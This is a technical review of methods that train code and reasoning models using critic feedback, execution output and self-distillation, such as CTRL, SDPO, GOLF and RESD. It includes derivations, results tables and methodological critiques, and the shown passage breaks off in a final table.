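Xie and colleagues used no human submissions or ratings. In the fine-tuning stage, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a program for each problem, and the researchers ran tests on it. The model then wrote feedback on the program, using a hint in its prompt based on the test results. If the program passed some tests, the hint gave a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. If it failed every test, the hint was to start again. The researchers removed the hints from the prompts before fine-tuning, so the model learned to write similar feedback without seeing any execution output.

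In the second stage, the researchers sampled feedback from the feedback model and trained that model with GRPO on the repair reward. The repair model was the original Qwen2.5-Coder, with its weights fixed. The researchers had tried PPO first, but the network that predicts rewards gave unstable estimates, possibly because it is hard to tell which part of a comment led to a successful repair.

The trained model's feedback contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and repair stops once the verdict is "correct". Training covered only one round of repair, but further rounds also helped. The share of CodeContests problems solved rose from 7.9% to 11.8% after one round, 14.2% after two, 15.2% after three and 16.2% after five. With the untrained model's feedback, it reached only 9.2% after five rounds. Most of the difference came from fixing more wrong programs (9.2% of all problems, compared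 with 3.8%), and the rest came from breaking fewer correct ones (0.9%, compared with 2.4%).

The repairs were also less similar to the original programs than those made with untrained feedback. This may be an advantage, because Verma found small models making minor edits to bad programs instead of reconsidering them. But the main results compare different sources of feedback and don't include a resampling baseline. A fair baseline would sample several new programs and use the trained model's verdicts to choose one, because CTRL also has to produce a final answer without running the tests.

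Larger changes may also have made some programs slower. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of programs revised using the trained model's feedback timed out, compared with 10.5% of the originals. One published comment suggests replacing a single pass through a string with nested loops over every substring, which is simpler but much slower on long strings. The overall pass rate still rose from 30.5% to 33.2%.

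### Guiding a stronger policy

A small feedback model would be especially useful if it could help a stronger policy. Xie and colleagues tested this by having their trained 32B model comment on programs written by GPT-4o, which solved more than twice as many CodeContests problems as Qwen2.5-Coder. The policy writes both the original programs and the repairs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after up to five rounds.

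| Source of feedback | Qwen policy, CodeContests | Qwen policy, LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o policy, CodeContests | GPT-4o policy, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 30.5 | 20.6 | 32.3 |
| Original Qwen model | 9.2 | 29.6 | 19.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 32.9 | 20.6 | 35.2 |
| Trained Qwen model | 16.2 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 34.1 |

On CodeContests, feedback from the trained model raised GPT-4o's score by nearly five points, while GPT-4o gained nothing from its own feedback. On LiveCodeBench, the trained model's feedback helped GPT-4o less than feedback from either untrained source. The researchers present their results as evidence that weaker models can supervise stronger ones. The CodeContests result supports this, but the LiveCodeBench result suggests that the effect depends on the problems.

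The feedback model still needs a minimum level of ability. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers gave Qwen models of three sizes the execution output and had them write feedback. Feedback from the 7B model did not help the 32B model and made the 14B model slightly worse. Neither this experiment nor the one with GPT-4o includes a recent frontier policy, whose remaining errors would probably be much harder for a 32B model to find.

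### Limiting answer leakage

CriticGPT and Critique-Coder mostly avoid the leakage problem because their rewards do not depend on a repair. CriticGPT's human raters may prefer a critique that includes the corrected code, but the code does not automatically affect the score. Critique-Coder's reward depends only on the critique's verdict.

CTRL's repair reward encourages the feedback model to write the solution. Xie and colleagues instructed the model not to provide direct solutions and discarded fine-tuning examples that mentioned the hint. They also never gave it a reference program, so it would have to solve the problem itself to reveal the answer. The feedback can still describe a detailed solution in words. In one published example, it names the data structure to use and explains how to process the input step by step.

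Asking the trained feedback model to solve the problems directly would help test whether the gain came from better diagnosis. If it solved as many as the policy did with its feedback, much of the gain might come from better problem-solving instead. Leakage seems less likely to explain the gain with GPT-4o, which was better at programming than the feedback model, although training may also have improved the feedback model's ability to solve problems.

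Chae and colleagues did less to prevent leakage. GPT-3.5 wrote their correct feedback while looking at the correct program, so the feedback model learned from comments that describe the answer. One comment's advice to print a list with the unpacking operator `*` is the entire fix. Some of the trained model's comments contain the corrected code. This makes the repair rate a poor measure of how well the model diagnoses errors, though the researchers treat it as a practical advantage. Removing code from each comment before passing it to the repair model would be a simple precaution.

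### Training both models together

Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, argue that correct feedback can be ineffective if the policy hasn't learned to use it. Their method, Bi-NAC, trains both models. The policy writes a program, the feedback model comments on it, and the policy writes a repair. Both models learn from whether the repair passes. If J is the expected pass rate, φ the feedback model's weights and θ the policy's, the goal is

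$$\max_\phi \; J\big(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta J(\phi, \theta)$$

The best feedback model is the one whose feedback leads to the most successful repairs after the policy has fully adapted to it. Finding this fully adapted policy exactly would be impractical, so the method updates both models during training. The feedback model's update includes a term that compares the current policy with a better-adapted one.

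A pair of 1-billion-parameter models solved 35.4% of 500 mathematics problems with no training, 38.0% when only the feedback model was trained, and 46.6% with the full method. Training both models without the comparison term gave 41.8%. Training only the policy to make second attempts, with a fixed request to think carefully in place of real feedback, gave 39.6%, which was still higher than training only the feedback model.

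The gain was smaller on code. With 8-billion-parameter models, Bi-NAC solved 79.8% of MBPP tasks, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained with the fixed request and 72.8% for two untrained models. Most of the improvement over the untrained pair therefore did not require specific feedback. A single 1B model that wrote both the programs and the feedback scored 65.2% on MBPP, close to the 66.7% for two separate 1B models, so a separate feedback model may not be worth the extra memory.

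A feedback model trained with one policy may also be less useful to others. Singh and colleagues paired Llama and Qwen models and found similar scores, but this shows only that the method works for different pairs, not that feedback learned with one policy helps another. Chae and colleagues tested their trained feedback model with CodeGemma, a repair model from a different family. On a set of HumanEval programs with planted bugs, its feedback raised CodeGemma's repair rate by 6.0 points, compared with 13.4 points for DeepSeek-Coder. Plain execution output raised CodeGemma's rate by 7.9 points.

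## Turning feedback into a reinforcement learning signal

CTRL and Bi-NAC give each comment a single score based on whether the repair passes. GRPO likewise gives each of the policy's programs a single score based on whether it passes, so it penalizes every token of a failing program equally and gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails.

Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard tasks. If the policy solves a task 2% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is an 85% chance (0.98⁸) that all eight fail. These attempts may produce eight informative error messages that GRPO cannot use.

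Distillation avoids both problems by training the policy to match a teacher's probabilities at every token. However, developers of the best models have no stronger teacher, and a separate teacher takes up memory. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) puts the memory saving at 40% to 60% but reports no measurements of its own.

### Rescoring the policy's own tokens

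Hübotter and colleagues call their version self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO. It has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of programs for a task, and a computer tests them.
2. For each program, the training code builds a second prompt from the task and some extra text, f. This text can include the execution output and a correct program, if any attempt in the group passed.
3. The self-teacher, which is the same model with the longer prompt, calculates how probable each token of the original program would have been. It doesn't write a new program.
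4. The update moves the policy's probabilities, calculated without f, toward the self-teacher's.

The coding experiments used execution output as the feedback f, not written diagnoses, but f can be any text. In one demonstration, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The self-teacher's probabilities differed from the policy's mainly where the program set the end of the range.

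To derive the update, let p(v) be the policy's probability for token v at position t, and q(v) the self-teacher's:

$$p(v) = \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad q(v) = \pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the task and y_{<t} is the part of the program before position t. SDPO minimizes KL(p‖q), added up over all positions. The update treats q as fixed, because otherwise training could close the gap by making the model ignore f. Differentiating the divergence at one position gives

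$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v \nabla p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + \sum_v \nabla p(v)$$

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since ∇p(v) equals p(v)∇log p(v), the remaining sum is an average over the policy's own predictions:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\;\nabla \log p(v)\right]$$

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to this gradient. The resulting update has the form of a reinforcement learning update, with the log-ratio in place of the advantage. For attempt i at a task, the two methods therefore differ as follows:

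$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G), \qquad A_{i,t}^{\text{SDPO}}(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

SDPO's advantage is the only one that depends on the position t and the token v. It is positive where f makes a token more probable, negative where f makes it less probable, and zero where f makes no difference. The derivation ignores how early tokens affect later text. Hübotter and colleagues also tried an update that includes this effect and found no measurable gain.

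The following example uses invented probabilities for the summing program. The self-teacher is given feedback that one list should give 19 instead of −1. The GRPO columns assume a group of four attempts.

| Token | Policy | Self-teacher | SDPO advantage | GRPO, one attempt passes | GRPO, all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `def` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| `.` after the first `lst` | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.59 | −0.25 | 0 |
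| `sort` | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| `lst` after `sum(` | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.25 | 0 |
| `=` after the first `lst` (not written) | 0.10 | 0.50 | +1.61 | None | None |

SDPO leaves `def` and `sort` alone and penalizes the places where the program should have filtered the list. It also favours a token the policy never wrote, the equals sign that would begin the filtering line, whereas GRPO assigns advantages only to tokens the policy wrote. SDPO's advantages also don't depend on another attempt passing.

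The self-teacher can score all the tokens of a finished program at once, so SDPO adds little computing time. To save memory, the main coding runs compared only the policy's 20 most likely tokens at each position and grouped the rest together.

### Results on LiveCodeBench

SDPO reached 48.8% with Qwen3-8B on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues found that it matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many programs. Each score is an average over three runs with a standard deviation below one point, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Three variants of GRPO did no better than the original. SDPO's advantage was largest on medium and hard problems.

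The paper also compares the 48.8% with public leaderboard scores of 40.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39.7% for Claude Opus 4. This comparison is misleading because the policy trained on the same questions used to score it. The researchers describe separate training and test questions for their science experiments, but for LiveCodeBench they divide only the tests. "Public" tests supply the execution output during training, and "private" tests determine the score. Because the public tests are a random half of the private ones, the score also includes tests that the policy trained on.

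Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed the same procedure in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*. They used half of the private tests for the 131 questions to provide feedback during training, and the full private set to compute the score.

With the listed settings, Qwen3-8B would write 20,480 programs over 80 training steps, each with 32 questions and eight attempts per question. That is about 156 attempts at each question in total, with the test results available. The published Claude scores come from models that had not practiced on the questions in this way. A fair comparison would train Qwen3-8B on older problems and test it on these questions.

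The comparison with GRPO is fairer, since both methods trained on the same 131 problems. But it shows how quickly each method learns those problems, and that speed may not carry over to new ones. A program that stored the expected outputs of the public tests would fail the other tests, so memorizing test cases can't explain the whole score. The policy could still have learned which algorithm each problem needs.

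The evidence of generalization is better outside programming. In the experiments on science questions and tool use, which had separate test questions, SDPO averaged about 70% after five hours of training and GRPO about 67%, though GRPO did better in biology for both models tested and in tool use for one. The extra text in these experiments was a successful attempt from the same group rather than an error message, so the results support rescoring tokens but don't show that execution output teaches skills that transfer to new coding problems.

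### Model size and the source of the gain

SDPO works only if the model can use the extra text to recognize what was wrong with its attempt. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for small models and grew with model size. In the older Qwen2.5 family, SDPO beat GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model but did worse on the 1.5-billion-parameter one. A small model may not connect an error message to the right line, in which case SDPO trains the policy on a mistaken correction.

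Mixing the two advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8B model. That was the largest model in these comparisons, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at the size of frontier models.

SDPO uses more information than GRPO and assigns it to particular tokens. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each program and gave every token that average. This sequence-level version still beat GRPO. Scoring one likely token at each position did better, and scoring the 100 most likely tokens did best. Both the extra information and its placement therefore seem to matter. Part of the sequence-level gain could come from groups in which every attempt failed, since those give GRPO no learning signal. Comparing the methods only on groups with mixed results would show how much.

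The self-teacher's updates also need some limit, because a teacher that always uses the policy's latest weights can pick up the policy's errors and reinforce them. The table shows the best accuracy within 90 training steps for four kinds of teacher.

| Self-teacher | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The policy's latest weights | 36.1% |
| The original weights, frozen | 48.8% |
| A slowly updated average of the policy's weights | 49.3% |
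| Predictions mixed with those of the original teacher | 50.6% |

The run whose teacher used the latest weights eventually diverged, and its best score was below GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues call updating the teacher critical, but the frozen teacher came within two points of the best result. In this experiment, keeping the teacher stable mattered much more than letting it improve.

### Learning before the first success

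SDPO can begin to learn a task before any attempt passes. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine problems for which 64 attempts by the original Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of including a correct program. They trained a separate copy of the model on each problem until it found a solution.

Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for the baseline of resampling from the original model. A long conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt found one in 35.6%, perhaps because the oldest feedback no longer fit in the prompt. The self-teacher could solve almost none of these problems at the start, but its token-level corrections still moved the policy toward a solution.

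The paper's headline figure, that SDPO needed a third as many attempts, applies to reaching a 22% chance of success on the very hard problems. Averaged over those problems, with failed runs counted as 2,750 attempts, SDPO needed 1,739 attempts and resampling needed 2,180. In a wider set of 19 hard problems, resampling was faster on average for eight. The comparison included only problems that at least one of the methods had solved, and only one problem was solved by SDPO alone.

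### Making the second attempt improve the first

A more familiar approach is to give the policy the feedback, have it try again and reward both attempts. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that this usually improves the first attempt little more than ordinary training does. Their experiments cover puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, but not code.

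The objective explains why. With two attempts, the policy maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y_0, x) + R(y_1, x)\big]$$

where y₀ is the first attempt and y₁ the second, written after feedback f. The policy can raise the second reward by getting better at following feedback, but a user who wants a correct answer immediately has no feedback to give. Nothing in the objective requires the lesson from f to affect how the policy writes y₀. The first reward still trains the first attempt, but only through the same pass or failure that GRPO already uses.

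Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with comments from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. They compared GRPO with two methods of their own. One trains the policy to imitate its second attempts, and the other also trains it to predict the feedback. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt, without feedback. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying, and MATH500 is a set of math problems.

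| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Imitating the second attempt | Predicting the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

Seeing feedback during ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no difference to the first-attempt score on the tasks shown, except on Binary Matrix, where two-attempt training raised it to 95.0%.

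**Imitating the second attempt.** The policy writes y₁ with the feedback in its prompt, and the update makes y₁ more probable given only the task. As in ILF, the samples come from a different distribution than the one being trained, so an unbiased estimate needs importance weights. The weight of each answer is

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x, y_0, f)}$$

This ratio is a product over all tokens, so small differences accumulate. If each token is 2% less probable without the feedback, the weight of a 500-token answer is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If each is 2% more probable, the weight is about 20,000. A few answers can then dominate an update. Limiting the weights still left training unstable, so Song and colleagues dropped them and accepted some bias. Their update direction is

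$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_1, x) - b)\;\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\big]$$

where b is a baseline. The usual choice in GRPO would be the average reward of the second attempts. But suppose four first attempts fail and the feedback leads to four correct second attempts. The average is 1, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from four successful corrections. Song and colleagues instead set b to the average reward of the first attempts. In the example this is 0, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1. The signal disappears only as the policy learns to succeed without feedback.

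Filtering in the style of ILF is a special case of this update. If b is 0, the expression becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y_1, x)\;\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\big]$$

Since R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, failed second attempts contribute nothing, and training becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the successful ones with equal weights. ILF's final training step has this form, although ILF also used human comments and a separate repair model. With a baseline above zero, failed second attempts have negative advantages, so they also contribute to learning. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, filtering out failed attempts did worse than the full method.

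**Predicting the feedback.** The policy reads the task and its own attempt, then learns to predict the comment that the feedback model wrote. The full objective is

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(f \mid x, y)\big]$$

where λ sets the weight of the prediction task and the prompt asks for a critique instead of an answer. It isn't obvious that this should improve the answers, since the policy is learning to write comments. The researchers' explanation is that rewards are rare at first while comments arrive after every failure. A policy that solves 0.1% of Binary Matrix tasks needs about a thousand attempts to see one success, but it gets a comment on each of the other 999. Learning to predict them may develop internal features that are also useful for solving the task. A theoretical analysis supports this, but only for a simplified model early in training.

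A policy trained this way can also write its own feedback when no other source is available. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, self-written feedback improved its answers further, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

To check whether the content of the comments mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Imitating the second attempt then worked less well. The extra attempt therefore can't be the whole explanation for the improvement, but answer leakage could still be part of it. The feedback model was about 30 times as large as the policy, and the main comparison doesn't include training directly on the larger model's answers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the larger model's knowledge, passed on through its comments.

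For code, the case for these methods depends on the kind of feedback. An agent can still run its programs and read the error messages after training, so learning to use execution output remains valuable. A human reviewer's comments usually aren't available for the next task, so the policy has to learn from them during training. Song and colleagues study the second situation.

### Feedback on parts of a program and on groups of attempts

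*Text2Grad* (2025) trains a reward model that converts written critiques into rewards for individual tokens or spans (short stretches of text), according to Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. On the summing program, a comment about negative numbers might produce a negative reward for `sum(lst[:3])` but not for the function's name.

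This locates the fault more precisely than a single reward for the whole program. But as Song and colleagues point out, reducing the comment to a set of numbers still discards part of it. A negative reward for `sum(lst[:3])` doesn't show that the list needs a filter. SDPO can retain this information by raising the probability of the tokens that would begin a filter.

Huang and colleagues' own method, GOLF, addresses groups in which every attempt fails. It puts several failed attempts and their feedback into one prompt, from which the policy writes a group of repairs. If every original attempt failed but a repair passes, GOLF replaces a randomly chosen failed attempt with that repair.

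In a group of four, the replacement gives the repair an advantage of 0.75 and each remaining failure −0.25, so GRPO gets a nonzero learning signal. GOLF makes this substitution only when every original attempt in the group failed. Substituting a good repair into every group worked less well on tests of chat and writing. GOLF also trains the policy on the repair task, so the repairs should improve over time.

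Combining attempts can help because they may fail in different ways. One program might remove the negative numbers from a list but leave it unsorted, while another sorts the list but keeps the negative numbers. In experiments on mathematics, instruction following and general writing, removing either the other attempts or the critiques lowered the scores.

On LiveCodeBench, where the feedback was execution output, Qwen3-8B reached 47.7% with GOLF, 47.5% with SDPO and 44.1% with GRPO. GOLF's lead over SDPO is about a quarter of one question out of 131. GOLF reached GRPO's accuracy in about two-thirds as many training steps, but each GOLF step also generates a group of repairs, so it may not have generated fewer programs overall.

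### Credit for generic tokens

Shen, Huang and colleagues argue that SDPO's advantages also reward text that has little to do with the task. They begin with what the log-ratio measures. If the model's predictions with and without f are consistent with one joint probability distribution P, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log\frac{P(f \mid x, y_{<t}, v)}{P(f \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

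So a token has a positive advantage if writing it makes the extra text f more predictable. Choosing the right algorithm can do this, but so can a stock phrase that often appears in successful answers. In one example about a binary string, `import` and "To solve this problem efficiently" had advantages about as high as the words describing the algorithm. The consistency assumption is only an approximation, since nothing in the training guarantees it, but the example shows the same problem without relying on it.

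Their correction, CREDIT, scores the program once more with a different task in the prompt. A token that remains likely under the wrong task is probably generic. If q′(v) is the self-teacher's probability with the wrong task, the new advantage is

$$A^{\text{CREDIT}}(v) = \log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} - \lambda \log q'(v)$$

Suppose that `import` and `swap` are both possible next tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.2, and the self-teacher gives each 0.3, so SDPO's advantage is 0.41 for both. With the wrong task in the prompt, the probability of `import` is still 0.3, while that of `swap` falls to 0.001. With λ = 0.1, the advantages become 0.53 and 1.10, and the update favours `swap`. (These probabilities are invented.)

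CREDIT scored 49.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 48.1% for SDPO, and each training step took about 1% longer. The 1.7-point gain is about two questions, and the researchers don't report how much it varied between runs. They also tested different values of λ on these questions, and the value they used was among the best, which could make the gain look slightly larger than it is. Large values removed too much of the useful signal.

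On separate test questions in science and tool use, CREDIT raised SDPO's average by 1.0 point for Qwen3-8B and by 4.4 points for OLMo-3 7B. More than half of the OLMo gain came from biology, where the margins of error were more than 11 points. The criticism of SDPO convincingly explains what its advantages measure, but there is still little evidence that this lowers accuracy on code by much.

The LiveCodeBench results for Qwen3-8B from these experiments are similar.

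| Experiment | GRPO | SDPO | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | 41.2% | 48.8% | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 44.1% | 47.5% | 47.7% (GOLF) |
| Shen, Huang and colleagues | Shown only in a graph | 48.1% | 49.8% (CREDIT) |

Largely the same team at Xiaohongshu ran both later experiments and got close to the original SDPO score, which makes a fault in the first implementation less likely. But SDPO's lead over GRPO fell from 7.6 points to 3.4 in the GOLF experiment, so it depends partly on how well the researchers set up GRPO. Huang and colleagues also describe stricter scoring, using only tests held back from training. All three experiments trained and scored the policy on the same questions, so their agreement doesn't show whether the gains extend to new problems.

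### Reversing the signal

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) criticize self-distillation more strongly in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, arguing that in mathematics it teaches the policy to write as if it already had the answer. The self-teacher is usually given a correct solution, so it assigns a low probability to words such as "Wait" and "Maybe", which a model often writes when it reconsiders its approach. The policy doesn't have the solution and may need that reconsideration to find it.

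In experiments with Qwen3-8B, GRPO averaged 57.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding ordinary self-distillation to GRPO lowered the average to 30.6%. Reversing the sign of the self-distillation, so that training moves the policy away from the self-teacher, raised the average to 65.7%. The reversed method also beat GRPO on average for the other four models tested.

For a token with log-ratio u, the reversed advantage, which the method adds to GRPO's with a fixed weight, is

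$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log(1 + e^{u}) - \log 2\big)$$

This term is positive when the self-teacher gives the token a lower probability than the policy does. It is capped at 0.35 so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the update. The method switches the term off when the self-teacher's predictions become too certain. Without that safeguard, two of three models eventually collapsed.

Hübotter and colleagues had observed the same shortening of answers and considered it a benefit. In their science experiments, SDPO's answers were about a third as long as GRPO's and more accurate on average. In one of their examples, GRPO's answer repeats one calculation four times and contains "Wait" 25 times. Both views can be right, since some reconsideration is useful and some is repetition. The kind that self-distillation removes probably depends on how much searching the task requires.

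For code, reversing the signal seems harder to justify. In the invented example for the summing program, the unfiltered `lst` after `sum(` has a log-ratio of −1.39 and a reversed advantage of about +0.23, which encourages the bug. The equals sign that would begin the repair has a log-ratio of +1.61 and a reversed advantage of −0.55, which discourages the fix. GRPO's reward may counteract this if another attempt in the group passes, but not if they all fail. The method is better suited to text in which the policy is still looking for an approach than to a line that feedback has correctly identified as wrong.

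The coding gains are small. After training on a separate set of programming tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 41.6% on the extended HumanEval with the reversed signal and 40.4% with GRPO. On the extended MBPP, it scored 63.3% and 61.0%. Unlike the LiveCodeBench results, these come from tasks outside the training set. However, the comparison leaves out ordinary self-distillation, so it doesn't show whether reversing the sign was necessary for code.

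The CREDIT experiments give some evidence that it wasn't. SDPO's score on LiveCodeBench improved when Qwen3-8B was allowed to reason at length before answering, even though suppressing reconsideration should do the most damage in that setting. But those runs again trained and scored on the same questions, and a policy that has trained on a problem many times needs to search less for an approach. Comparing GRPO, SDPO and the reversed signal on unseen contest problems, with long reasoning allowed, would test the criticism directly.

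## Choosing what the feedback says and where it applies

In self-distillation, the self-teacher differs from the policy mainly in having extra text in its prompt. In SDPO, this text is execution output or a passing program, but the same training procedure works with an explanation of the bug, a list of general lessons or a corrected copy of the attempt. Researchers can also choose which part of an attempt to correct. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the choice of text and the choice of which part to correct can both make a large difference, although several of the clearest results come from mathematics.

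### Error messages and earlier solutions

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench with four versions of the extra text. The solutions in that text were the policy's own passing attempts at the same problem, so no person or stronger model supplied an answer. The first results column shows the percentage of problems the self-teacher solved before training. The second shows the percentage of cases in which its new program produced the same execution output as the failed attempt. The third shows the percentage of problems the policy solved, without the extra text, after up to 60 training steps.

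| Text given to the self-teacher | Self-teacher before training | Same output as the failed attempt | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution output | 32.5 | 13.7 | 39.9 |
| A passing program | 42.4 | 12.1 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 10.1 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3 | 30.0 | 44.5 |

Execution output alone raised the policy's score from 27.9% to 39.9%, which is no better than the 41.2% GRPO reached in 80 steps. SDPO's lead over GRPO therefore seems to depend on having solutions as well as error messages.

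Passing programs and execution output work well together partly because they apply to different problems. SDPO's standard prompt includes a passing program if the group contains one, and execution output only if it doesn't. Adding execution output barely changed the self-teacher's initial accuracy, presumably because the self-teacher couldn't immediately solve problems on which every attempt had failed. The output still added 5.7 points after training. This fits SDPO's gains on very hard problems that the self-teacher could not yet solve.

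Quoting the failed attempt in the prompt lowered the final score from 48.3% to 44.5%. The self-teacher became three times as likely to write a program with the same execution output as the failed one. The trained policy also explored less. Its average entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

### Quoting only the correct steps

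In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that quoting an attempt can help if the quotation leaves out the mistake. They tested this only on mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B solved problems in numbered steps, and the much larger QwQ-32B compared each solution with a reference. QwQ-32B then copied the correct steps almost word for word, replaced the first wrong step with a correct one and finished the solution in the same style. The self-teacher received this corrected copy, which the researchers call step-aligned feedback.

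| Training signal | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | At least one of 12 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Step-aligned feedback | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The test set had only 30 problems, so the two kinds of self-distillation differ by a single problem in the last column. The researchers also used those same problems to pick the best checkpoint for each measure. The advantage over the reference solution could easily be smaller than it looks.

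The token-level examples give a plausible reason why step-aligned feedback would have an advantage over a reference solution. A reference solution uses different notation and wording from the policy's solution. With the reference in its prompt, the self-teacher lowered the probability of almost every token, even in a fully correct answer. With step-aligned feedback, it favoured the correct steps and penalized the tokens around the error.

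Two simpler formats did not have this effect. When the feedback quoted the wrong step and then corrected it, the self-teacher favoured the wrong step, apparently because models tend to repeat continuations that appeared earlier in the prompt. When the feedback said that a step was correct without repeating it, the self-teacher favoured other wordings and penalized the correct step. Kara and Ersoy suggest that the same copying tendency explains why SDPO did worse when its prompt included the failed attempt.

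Step-aligned feedback on the summing program would repeat the function header, add the missing filter and then repeat the sorting line. This experiment didn't test the format on code, but Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a shorter online account, includes one programming example. A function contains the condition `i % 3 = 0`, which is a syntax error because Python compares values with `==`. Feedback that gave the line number and suggested `==` changed the model's probabilities mostly around that error. The feedback was two short sentences and didn't quote the faulty line, so exact copying may matter less when feedback can give a line number.

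### Explaining failures when success is rare

SDPO can give the self-teacher a passing program only if the policy has written one. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that the policy almost never solves. In Manufactoria, the model writes a small machine in an unfamiliar programming language. The machine must read a tape of coloured symbols, such as GRBRBRY, and accept the tape if it contains a given pattern. Qwen3-4B initially solved these tasks in 0.38% of attempts, so almost every group of eight attempts would contain no success.

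The self-teacher then has only error messages, and a message that the machine rejected a valid tape doesn't show which state caused the error. SDPO's self-teacher also writes nothing before it scores the attempt, so it can't work through the failure step by step, as a model can when it explains a bug in words.

In Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation (RESD), the policy reads its program and the execution output after a failed attempt and explains what went wrong. It then turns the explanation into general lessons and adds any new ones to a list shared by all tasks. In later explanations, the policy tags each lesson as helpful, harmful or neutral. The system removes lessons with at least as many harmful tags as helpful ones, and it saves passing programs. The self-teacher receives the original execution output, the explanation, the lessons and any saved program for the same task.

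The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved the whole task. In the bouncing tasks, the model writes Python programs that simulate moving objects, and in FiNER, it labels terms in financial documents. The medium bouncing tasks used a 30-billion-parameter model. Each method made one attempt per prompt at each update.

| Task | Before training | SDPO | SDPO, also training on successes | RESD |
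|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactoria | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 35.80 |
| Bouncing objects, easy | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.25 |
| Bouncing objects, medium | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 7.25 |
| FiNER | 39.28 | 40.93 | 50.25 | 53.66 |

On Manufactoria, RESD solved the task in 189 of 528 test attempts, while the two baselines succeeded in 5 and 3. That gap is too large to be due to chance. However, a shared list of lessons suits these tasks unusually well. Every program uses the same small language and searches for a pattern, so a syntax rule learned from one failure applies to every other program. On the bouncing tasks, which use ordinary Python, the gains were only a few percentage points.

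With only one attempt per prompt, SDPO never had a passing program from the same group to use as an example. On FiNER, SDPO did much better with eight attempts than with one, but the single-attempt version with added explanations and lessons did better than both. Explanations can therefore partly replace successful examples, at least on that task.

Zhang and colleagues also removed each component of RESD in turn. The next table gives the percentage of individual tests passed, which is higher than the percentage of tasks solved.

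| Method | Manufactoria, average | Manufactoria, best of four attempts | Easy bouncing, best of four attempts | FiNER, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESD | 76.95 | 96.53 | 55.80 | 78.98 |
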